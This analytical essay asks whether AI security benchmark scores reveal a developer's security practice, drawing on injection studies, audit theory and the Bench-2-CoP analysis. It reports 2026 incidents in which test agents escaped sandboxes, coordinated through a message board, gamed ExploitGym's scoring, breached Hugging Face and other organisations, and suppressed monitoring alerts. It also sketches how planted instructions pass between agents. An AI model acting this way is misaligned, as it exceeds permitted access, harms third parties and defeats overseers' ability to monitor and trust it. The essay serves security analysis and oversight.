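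On a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, scored so that less knowledge counted as safer, the correlation between safety score and general capability was −86%, meaning that more capable models tended to know more about attacks. The correlation with the computing power used in training was almost the same. A developer could therefore climb a ranking of hacking knowledge by training a larger model, without hiring any more security engineers.

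More capable models, by contrast, are not consistently more resistant to attack. For three kinds of jailbreak, prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions, Ren and colleagues found correlations between capability and resistance of −28% to −43%, so more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to break. Their models date from 2024 or earlier. In the newer competition, more capable models suffered slightly fewer successful injections, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and, with only 13 models, could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a test of graduate-level science, yet attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports an earlier competition, found that GPT-4.5 was not proportionally more robust than GPT-4o, though it was about ten times larger.

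Dziemian and colleagues conclude that resistance to prompt injection depends more on the model family and how the developer trained it than on raw capability. This is the best support for the premise that a score reflects the developer's security practice. A good injection score probably reflects some deliberate work by the developer, though a good Cybench score may not.

The work may have gone into passing the test, though, which Abdelnabi and colleagues call "bench-maxxing". Results from BaxBench give a rough idea of how much knowing what a test checks can raise a score. When the prompt listed the weaknesses that the benchmark checks, the share of Claude Opus 4.5's applications that both worked and passed the security tests rose from 56.1% to 68.6% without any retraining, according to *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*. A developer that trained a model on such a list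 might gain more, and outsiders would see only the higher score.

### From the model to the company

A developer might train its model honestly and well against prompt injection and still leave its weights on a badly protected server. The people who train a model to ignore instructions planted in emails are usually not the people who manage passwords, vet contractors or lock the data centre. Treating all of this as one practice assumes that a company careful in one area will be careful in others. That is a reasonable guess about company culture, but checking it requires examining the other areas directly.

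*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls the general mistake an abstraction error, meaning a wrong conclusion about a whole organisation drawn from a correct finding about one part. The paper concerns audits of the most capable AI developers and argues that auditors should examine the company as a whole. Some of its many contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, and so might benefit from such audits, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. It applies more strongly to a benchmark score, which covers less than even a narrow audit. The paper describes four ways the error can arise.

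Portfolio blindness means judging a developer by its most visible or best-behaved system. A developer has many others, including unfinished models, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it was using the model heavily inside the company for coding, data generation and other agent work, at a time when only certain customers had access. The scores of Anthropic's generally available models did not cover the most capable model working on the company's own systems.

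Configuration drift makes a correct finding out of date or incomplete. The model may stay the same while the developer changes its instructions, filters, memory or tools. Suppose the bank's assistant passes an injection test in March, when it can only read email. In May the developer lets it send email too, and relaxes a filter that had annoyed users by blocking harmless messages. The March score is still accurate for the March product, but an injection that would have produced a misleading summary then can now make the assistant send a customer's file to a stranger.

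Security can also be non-compositional, meaning that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. Suppose the bank has one agent that reads confidential files but can't contact the outside world, and another that sends messages but can't access files. Each passes its own test because the reader can't leak anything and the sender has nothing to leak. But if the bank has the reader pass its summaries to the sender, an instruction planted in a file can reach the sender through a summary and make it send out confidential text. Conversely, Brundage and colleagues note that strong controls around a model with worrying abilities can keep the risk low, so a bad score for the model alone might make the company look worse than it is.

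Boundary mismatch is the most important error for the bank's inference. A developer's public service may have strict logins, usage limits and good abuse monitoring, while its training systems, code and stored weights have weaker protection. If a contractor's account can read the stored weights, a thief who takes over that account can bypass every safeguard in the product. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two leading AI companies, and they think other cases have probably stayed secret. Those thefts may not have involved the weights, and an injection benchmark would not have detected the weak point in any of them.

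A benchmark score alone rules out none of these errors. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by assurance level, and audits at the higher levels rule out more of them.

### Coverage of the EU Code of Practice

Many benchmarks together might cover what one can't. This has practical importance in the EU, where the AI Act puts special duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models and an accompanying Code of Practice turns these duties into specific commitments. Developers could be tempted to offer their benchmark results as proof that they comply.

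In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the Code is covered by popular benchmarks. They chose five of the benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google report in public documents, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions written by experts. They then compared each of the 194,955 questions in these six benchmarks with 13 capabilities on the Code's list, such as offensive hacking, and nine propensities, or behavioural tendencies, such as making up facts.

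There were too many questions to sort by hand, so the researchers used an AI model. Human experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the researchers tested three models against those labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, at 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement. It then classified the full set. A question could count towards several categories.

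| Category in the Code | Questions | Average share of a benchmark's relevant questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
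| Automated AI research and development | 0 | 0% |

The paper's totals vary slightly (another count gives 106,680 questions on hallucination), but not enough to affect the pattern. Many of the large totals also result from generous counting. For example, most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions, and are included only because Prandi and colleagues count a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination.

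They also grouped the categories into broader risks. The "cyber offence" group contains 1,595 questions, or 0.8% of the total, but 1,353 of these are about a general tendency to suggest or assist illegal acts. They conclude that public benchmarks alone can't provide enough evidence that a developer complies with the Code.

The very small counts are less certain than the large ones. If 31 questions in 194,955 concern hacking, a sample of 597 would contain about 0.1 such questions on average, so the experts' labels can't show how reliably Gemini recognises questions about hacking. Prandi and colleagues argue that the gaps are too large for classification errors to explain. This is convincing for the overall imbalance but harder to verify for each count of zero.

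The choice of benchmarks is a more important limit, because none of the six is a security benchmark. Adding Cybench's 40 challenges alone would more than double the 31 questions on hacking, so those questions are weak evidence of how thoroughly developers test their models' hacking skills. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission specialised, often confidential, tests from outside organisations.

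Adding security benchmarks would fill the row for offensive cyber capabilities, but a regulator still could not tell from them who can copy the weights. Bench-2-CoP covers capabilities and propensities, which are features of a model, and did not map security controls. Brundage and colleagues judge that the Code fully covers information security, including the theft of weights and customer data. A developer could therefore have a benchmark for all 22 categories without showing anything about how it meets its information security duties.

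### How far a score should change one's mind

A score can still be some evidence about the company. If careful developers score well more often than careless ones, for whatever reason, then a good score should raise the bank's confidence a little, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the increase.

Take an invented case. Before seeing any score, the bank thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer has a strong security programme. It believes that 80% of developers with strong programmes reach a certain score, and that 60% of those with weak programmes reach it too, because a large model helps both. If the developer reaches the score, then:

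P(strong programme, given the score) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 57%

The bank's confidence rises by only seven points because 80% of strong developers and 60% of weak ones reach the score. The size of the rise depends on the ratio between those rates, not on how impressive the score looks. A failure would be more informative, because 20% of strong developers and 40% of weak ones miss the score, and confidence would fall to 33%. The table shows the results for other invented rates.

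| Strong programmes that reach the result | Weak programmes that reach it | Confidence after success | Confidence after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| 98% | 97% | 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |

The middle row resembles a saturated benchmark. The bottom row might describe an inspection of access logs, which a company with a weak security programme would struggle to pass.

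Collecting more scores would help the bank less and less, because general capability raises many of them together. An eighth skill benchmark would add almost nothing to the first seven. Even if the results were independent once one knows how strong the programme is, each success would multiply the odds of a strong programme by only 80/60, or 4/3, so it would take eight successes to reach 90%.

Money creates a similar problem. Rich developers can afford both large models and large security teams, so scores and security could be correlated even if neither causes the other. But the bank already knows the developer is rich and has included that in its starting estimate, so it shouldn't count it again when it sees the score.

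To replace the invented rates with real ones, researchers would have to compare developers' scores with their breach records. A limited search found no study that does this. Such a study would be difficult because there are few leading developers and many breaches remain secret or undiscovered. With 13 companies, a correlation would have to reach about 0.55 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual test. A company with good monitoring may also find and report more breaches than one that never looks, which would make the better security programme appear worse. Single incidents, including those of 2026, can show that a developer with a high score can have a serious failure, but not how often this happens.

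### Where a score does bear on the developer

A score can change what a developer ought to do. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for releasing it to selected defenders instead of the public. Anthropic also planned to test new safeguards on its less powerful Opus models first, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The better a model is at hacking, the more damage a thief could do with its weights, so a high score is also a good reason to demand stronger protection for them, such as a move from RAND's SL2 to SL3. A developer or regulator can set in advance the score at which stricter duties automatically begin.

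This use of benchmarks avoids most of the problems above because it does not require assuming that the score came from good security practice. Someone still has to check whether the developer meets the duty. Releasing a model only to trusted customers reduces misuse by customers but does not stop an intruder from copying the weights.

A single failed item can also refute a specific claim about a product. If a developer says that its assistant never forwards files because of instructions in an email, one reproducible case disproves the claim, provided that the test is sound and the product was in its normal configuration. After the competition, no developer of the 13 models could truthfully call its model immune to prompt injection. But an assistant forwarding a file doesn't prove that the developer's whole security programme failed, because the programme may include a control that stops the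 file from leaving the network.

How a developer runs and reports its tests is more direct evidence about its habits than the scores are. The system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, begins with a list of corrections. Anthropic acknowledges, for example, that some material had actually come from Claude Opus 4.6, and updates an outside group's findings to match that group's latest report. Someone at the company evidently checked the document after publication and was willing to admit mistakes. That is a good sign, although it concerns how Anthropic reports tests, not how it protects model weights.

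People can also infer more from such signs than the signs prove. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue that safety claims about large language models became acceptable more because of the practices developers built around tools such as red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, than because of the tools' own abilities. They also think these practices support the commercial development of systems whose trustworthiness tests can establish only imperfectly. A developer chooses what to publish, and writing a good report costs less than running a good security programme.

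Promises that outsiders can check later are harder to fake. When Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview had found, over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. For some of these flaws, Carlini and colleagues instead published hashes, which are short codes computed from documents about the flaws. If anyone altered a document, it would no longer match its hash. They promised to release each document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. For any flaw Anthropic had reported by the day of the announcement, that deadline passed by 20 August 2026. Anyone can check whether the documents were released on time and whether they match the hashes.

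## What did the incidents of 2026 show about developers with high-scoring models?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. Both developers had models near the top of the cyber rankings. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had scored highest on exploitation in the original EVMbench study, and Claude Mythos Preview had solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic gave it.

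Those scores were good evidence of hacking skill, but they did not show how well the developers would contain agents that had it. OpenAI's case is more instructive because the company published a timeline of what its staff saw and did.

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. They ran in sandboxes, environments that should have no uncontrolled route to the internet. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, but most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a customer comparing the scores of released models would not have seen the prototype's.

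Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

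The run continued for another week, until the agents used an internal software server so heavily that it crashed. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. Even then, the leaders of incident detection and response didn't understand that the agents were communicating with each other, or why that mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

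The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself, according to KQED, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual activity in its own network. It told Hugging Face the same day and announced the incident on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). The company therefore disclosed the incident quickly once it understood what had happened, but that was 23 days after the alert of 27 June.

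The monitoring tool worked on 27 June, but incident response failed. ExploitGym has no item that tests incident response, so a model could score 100% even if the staff running it ignored every alarm.

### Strong protection in the wrong place

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym runs. Adding the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses could reduce that rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, another safeguard from its products, on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

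Both results come from OpenAI, and "could fall" describes a favourable case. If the results are right, a buyer who tested ChatGPT in June would have correctly found that it behaved much better than the system in the research environment did. This is the boundary mismatch that Brundage and colleagues warn about.

Some of the differences were deliberate. A test of maximum hacking ability needs a model without its usual restrictions, so running the test created part of the danger. The containment around the test reflected OpenAI's view of the threat at the time. Many research jobs shared one login to the internal software server, and the company's monitoring of models' written reasoning had concentrated on internal coding assistants rather than research runs.

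OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible test items, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents off their tasks. That is hard to reconcile with the company's own timeline. On 8 May an agent with an impossible task kept looking for a way round it, and on 12 May another agent left a message asking others for a missing file. These conditions had been present for two months. Staff did not know all of this at the time, but some had seen two of the results, the message board and the internet access.

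### What outsiders examined

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board. Within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym, and then they spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it.

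OpenAI's test setup failed to contain the agents, and any score it produced from those runs would have been almost meaningless as a measure of the skill that ExploitGym is supposed to test. The attack did leave little doubt that the agents could hack.

OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but excludes the 27 June decision to let the run continue and the 5 July discovery of the compromised server. The public must rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the organisational failures, which matter most to a judgement of its security practice. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped to validate the main findings, but it was working for OpenAI. The account is unflattering enough to be believable, but it gives little explanation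 of why the on-call staff decided to let the run continue.

### Other incidents and late disclosures

Claude models breached three organizations during tests that Anthropic had configured incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that the tests dated back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, so the earliest took at least three months to become public. The practice that failed was a basic one, confirming before an agent starts attacking that its targets are the practice systems and that it can't reach any others.

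Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the incidents admitted after the Hugging Face attack.

On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models. The earliest case dates from October 2025, when a model under test uploaded a file to a public site so that it could cite the file as a source. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after other people had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, which distributes software packages. In early September, Reuters had revealed that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant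 German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

As that answer shows, a developer can report every "security incident" promptly and still say nothing about an agent taking over somebody else's website, if its definition excludes such cases. OpenAI has since promised criteria for unauthorised activity that falls short of a breach. Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected incident. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* gives the deadlines as six business days for a case that is ready to publish and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, can take longer, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would have no fixed deadline.

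### A breach at a supplier

AI developers also have the same security problems as other companies. In November 2025, OpenAI and its data analytics vendor, Mixpanel, disclosed a breach, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Vendor Mixpanel Face Lawsuit After Data Breach*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) reports that the breach affected thousands of users. Jon Woodard, a Californian who sued both companies on 1 December, alleges that hackers obtained names, email addresses, locations, user IDs, and browser and operating system details.

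The lawsuit's claim that OpenAI failed in a duty to protect the data is an allegation, without a verdict so far. But the case shows that customers' data can be exposed for reasons unrelated to a model's behavior. No agent misbehaved, and a perfect score on every injection and hacking benchmark would not have protected the names and addresses. Assessing OpenAI's security practice in this case requires knowing what data it sent to the supplier, whether it needed to send it and how it had checked the supplier's security.

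The companies also disclosed the Mixpanel breach much faster than developers disclosed most of the agent incidents.

| Event | When it happened | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model uploads a file to cite it | October 2025 | OpenAI's report, 16 September 2026 |
| Breach at Mixpanel, OpenAI's supplier | November 2025 | Both companies' disclosure, the same month |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Spring 2026 | Reuters' report, early September 2026 |
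| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic's disclosure, 30 July 2026 |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face's notice, 16 July, and OpenAI's, 21 July |

The events in the table differ greatly in seriousness, and an uploaded file harms far fewer people than a leak of customer data. Still, companies have long experience of reporting stolen personal data, while OpenAI had no published procedure for reporting an agent's misconduct until September 2026.

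### New controls at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's plan of August 2026 addressed the failures in its timeline fairly directly. High-risk research jobs must now run inside virtual machines, which separate the agent's code from the computer underneath, with two independent layers of network restrictions around them. Monitoring systems track the models' reasoning and actions and can call in staff at any hour. The run on 27 June continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

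The company then tested the monitoring on recordings of the July activity. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This evidence is useful but fairly weak, because the designers already knew what the attack looked like. The test also covered only detection, and OpenAI did not act on an alert it had two weeks before the attack.

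A better test came on 20 September, when a model in training reached the live internet through a network misconfiguration. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese news site IT之家. OpenAI detected and responded to this incident far better than the one in June, but containment had failed again, two months after the company began rebuilding it.

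On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before developers continue any training run of this kind for a leading model. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, and OpenAI admits that its own documents are not yet as rigorous.

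In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Every job in which a model works as an agent must have an approved safety case, and the shared software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the model stops producing output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. If Control Room breaks down, all jobs lose access to the models. OpenAI put the mechanism in the shared software because researchers change the code for individual jobs too often for a safeguard there to be reliable. A 35-second stop would not have helped on 27 June, because nobody gave the instruction.

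OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out these measures for three stages: research, internal use and release to customers. Training environments for the most capable models no longer have live internet access, and safety cases must include evidence about a model's behaviour throughout training, which OpenAI says slows its releases. Inside the company, employees may give a model access to the wider internet, Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Sandboxing gives much less protection at this stage, so the company relies more on the model's training and on live monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses in which a model has tools. OpenAI has also given four outside evaluators access to its models and systems.

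Anthropic described its response on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A company that stops work loses time against its competitors, so these pauses are stronger evidence of commitment than a new policy document would be. The pauses don't show whether the tests were safe when they restarted.

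In its August account of the changes, OpenAI says it expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. If so, benchmark scores could become more relevant to a developer's own security, because a developer with a higher-scoring model may find flaws in its own systems faster. The developer would still have to use the model on the right systems and fix the flaws it found.

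### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company failed to secure and monitor its model testing, creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he also alleges in the suit that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes while assuring the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight. Bonta calls the Hugging Face hack one of 80 known incidents and the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

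California is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged conduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The suit also cites OpenAI's early October report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If that is accurate, it weakens the case for relying on monitoring during internal use, where OpenAI now depends on it most.

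OpenAI answers that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It points to its published reports, stronger safeguards and new procedure for identifying misconduct by agents, and says it will keep working with the attorney general's office. The incidents at other developers support its first point, but a company can still handle an industry-wide problem carelessly. OpenAI itself decided to continue on 27 June, and the court will have to consider what the company's staff could reasonably have known that day.

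### The missing comparison

Bonta's count of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs it came from. OpenAI says it has searched the records of millions of runs for signs of misconduct. Eighty incidents would be one in 12,500 if there were one million runs, and one in 125,000 if there were ten million. Neither figure is an estimate of OpenAI's actual rate, because Bonta's count may not refer to the same runs or use the same definition of an incident. Even a low rate is a concern if a single run can break into another company.

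Nobody has published comparable rates for other developers, and all these cases are known only because something went wrong. Tests that end safely don't usually make the news. AISI's wrongly configured task was reported even though it ended without damage, but one case can't show how often careful organisations avoid harm.

Even a full count of incidents would be unfair to developers with strong models, because a more capable agent is more likely to get past the same controls. In a hypothetical example, weak controls might fail in 1% of tests of a mediocre model and 20% of tests of an excellent one, while strong controls fail in 0.1% and 5%. The developer with the excellent model and strong controls would then have five times the failure rate of the developer with the mediocre model and weak controls (5% against 1%), so ranking the two by incidents would wrongly put the one with weak controls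 first.

OpenAI told Axios that its incidents resulted from inadequate security controls combined with models that had advanced faster than it expected. The incidents therefore show that developers with high-scoring models need better security, and that at least two of them did not have enough when they ran their tests. They are not evidence that such developers have worse security than others.

Differences in disclosure also distort the comparison, as they do with breach records. OpenAI followed good practice by publishing the timeline of missed warnings, although the missed warnings themselves count against it. Its handling of the German wiki episode also counts against it, because it knew about the episode for months and the public learned of it from Reuters.

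## Why is security by design hard to score item by item?

Containment and incident response failed at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, and ExploitGym has no items for either. Even with items for these and for patching, access control and everything else in a security programme, security by design would be hard to score, because much of what it achieves is visible only in the design itself, in comparisons between runs, in the way parts fit together, or over months of operation.

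In *On AI Security*, Schneier (2026) recommended a report on the subject. According to its summary, security is an emergent systemic property, meaning one that belongs to a whole system and not to its parts, so there will be no "security meter" for AI. But "emergent" is vague and covers at least five separate problems, some of which testers can partly solve.

### Tests can find flaws but can't rule them out

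In *On the reliability of programs*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the example of a computer at his university that multiplied 27-bit numbers. Two such numbers can form 2^54 different pairs, and the machine did about 2^14 multiplications a second, so trying every pair once would take 2^40 seconds, or about 35,000 years, which Dijkstra rounded to 30,000. A processor that did a billion multiplications a second would finish the same test in about seven months. At that speed, testing every pair of 64-bit numbers, the size modern processors use, would take more than 10^22 years.

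Testers can therefore check only a tiny sample of cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing is very effective at showing that bugs are present, but can never show that there are none. The problem is worse in large programs because every part must be correct. If a program has N parts, and each is correct with probability p independently of the others, the whole program is correct with probability p^N. With 1,000 parts that are each 99.9% likely to be correct, that probability is about 37%.

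In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) found the same asymmetry in security. If a thief copies a developer's weights, they were not secure, but if nobody has copied them, they may be secure or the theft may not have happened yet. Owners want their property to stay safe indefinitely, and nobody can observe the indefinite future. Herley had used a password of six lowercase characters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't prove the password was secure.

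A benchmark designer can avoid this problem by testing for something observable, such as whether an assistant ignores 100 particular planted instructions. Herley accepts that anyone can check whether a system meets a set of stated goals like this. But an attacker may use a method that isn't on the list, and then the system fails despite having met every goal. Designers usually respond by adding the new attack to the list, and in doing so they admit that the list was only a substitute for what they wanted.

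Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, wanted software to have strength ratings like those of safes, which testers rate by how long they resist attack. In *On the Brittleness of Software and the Infeasibility of Security Metrics* (2006), he reluctantly concluded that this was impossible with the software of the time. A single bug can defeat a defence completely, and extra layers add less than one might expect, because an attacker with a copy of the system can work on each layer separately.

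If a system has four layers that each take 100 tries to break, an attacker who can break them one at a time needs 400 tries. An attacker who had to get all four right at once, with no sign of which had failed, might need 100^4, or 100 million. Bellovin thought that security would become measurable only if designers could build defences whose difficulty multiplies in this way, and that nobody knew how. RAND's SL4 calls for four independent layers of security, but an auditor can't tell from the number of layers alone whether an attacker faces something like 400 tries or 100 million.

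Programmers who believe in testing have long found Dijkstra's remark unfair. Ron Jeffries replies that no method, including formal proof, gives complete certainty, and that testing can reduce errors to whatever level the customer will pay for. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra accepted that if a function has a finite set of inputs, trying them all proves it correct. When there are too many inputs to try, mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification. *Dijkstra's Aircraft* (Brucker, 2016) mentions successful proofs for complete kernels, the central parts of operating systems.

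These replies work well for accidental errors. If an internal service accepts only ten commands, the team should test all ten. But an attacker looks for the input the testers missed, so a low failure rate is less reassuring in security than in payroll software. Proofs cover every input, though only under assumptions about the attacker. According to Herley, if the designers wrongly assume that attackers can't do something, they learn of the mistake when an attack succeeds.

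*Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as philosophers of science such as Karl Popper held that theories do. This suits definite claims, such as "no single employee account can copy the weights", because one successful copy shows the team what to repair, whereas a benchmark total would count it as one lost mark.

### Leaks that no single run reveals

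Some security requirements depend on what a system would have done in other circumstances, so nobody can check them from the record of one run. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) works out the mathematics and calls such a record a trace, a sequence of the states the system passes through. For other policies, a tester can judge each trace separately. One of the paper's examples is a rule that a program may not write to the network after reading a file. If a trace contains a file read followed by a network write, the program broke the rule, whatever happened in other runs.

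Confidentiality is different because testing it requires comparing two runs. The standard definition, Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference, requires that the commands of users with a high security clearance have no effect on what users with a low clearance can see. A tester therefore has to check whether low-clearance users would see the same thing in an otherwise identical run without those commands.

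For example, a program might store a secret bit, either 0 or 1, and print one digit publicly. A harmless version prints the result of a coin toss, while a leaky version prints the secret.

| Secret bit | The harmless program can print | The leaky program prints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

Suppose a grader marks one run at a time and can see both the secret and the output. To pass the harmless program every time, the grader has to accept all four combinations of secret and output. The leaky program produces only two of those four, so it also passes every time. No rule for marking single runs can separate the two programs, however many runs the grader marks.

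In Clarkson and Schneider's notation, a system is the set T of all its possible traces. An ordinary property P is a set of permitted traces, and the system satisfies it if every trace is permitted (T ⊆ P). A hyperproperty H is a set of permitted systems, and the system satisfies it if T is one of them (T ∈ H). Removing traces from a system can make it violate a hyperproperty but not an ordinary property. For example, the leaky program is the harmless one with two of its four possible traces removed.

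The same thing could happen in an AI product. A bank's assistant that has read a confidential file about a takeover might greet outsiders with "Hello" if the takeover is going ahead and "Hi" if it isn't. Each reply is polite and contains nothing confidential, so a grader who reads the replies one by one would pass them all. But an outsider who knows the pattern could tell from the greeting whether the takeover is going ahead.

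Testers can catch this by running the assistant twice with the same question and changing only the confidential file. If the greeting changes with the file, something is leaking. Clarkson and Schneider prove more generally that if a violation always shows up in some set of at most k traces, a tester can treat k copies of the system as one larger system and check an ordinary property of that system. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* describes using this technique, called self-composition, with tools that engineers already use to check high-level designs of industrial systems. The limit therefore applies to scoring single runs, and a benchmark could make each item a pair of runs.

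Paired items need to be run repeatedly because language models usually vary their answers at random. The harmless coin-tossing program will, by chance, print 0 for a secret 0 and then 1 for a secret 1 a quarter of the time, so a single pair can't show whether its output depends on the secret. Over ten runs, the chance that its output matches the secret every time falls to one in 1,024.

A program can also leak a secret even though its output varies from run to run. Clarkson and Schneider describe one that prints 0, 1 or the secret bit. It can print either digit whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. But if it picks among the three options equally often, its output matches the secret two times out of three. To detect this leak, testers would have to count how often each output occurs over many runs.

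For some policies, no fixed number of runs is enough to reveal every violation. Suppose a system splits each secret into shares, and an attacker needs all of them to reconstruct it. If each run reveals one share, a secret in three shares takes three runs to leak and a secret in fifty shares takes fifty. A benchmark that compares runs in pairs would miss both leaks, and one that compares ten at a time would miss the second. A designer can more easily prevent leaks like the assistant's greeting, by not giving the assistant the confidential file when it is talking to outsiders.

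### Secure parts in an insecure whole

A system can leak a secret even when each of its parts passes thorough paired tests. Suppose one program publishes a random bit every morning. A second program receives that bit and a secret bit, and publishes 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. The first program never sees the secret. The second publishes 0 half the time whatever the secret is, so a tester who examines it alone, without seeing the random bit, will find no leak even after thousands of paired runs. But anyone who reads both outputs can work out the secret, because the second program is secure only while the random bit stays private.

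Security researchers studied this problem formally in the 1980s and 1990s, partly because they wanted to build large secure networks from components they had already verified. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference still holds when systems are joined without feedback. Feedback means that a system's output returns to its own input, perhaps through other systems. With feedback, a combination of secure systems can be insecure, though Zakinthinos and Lee also give a method of joining them that avoids this.

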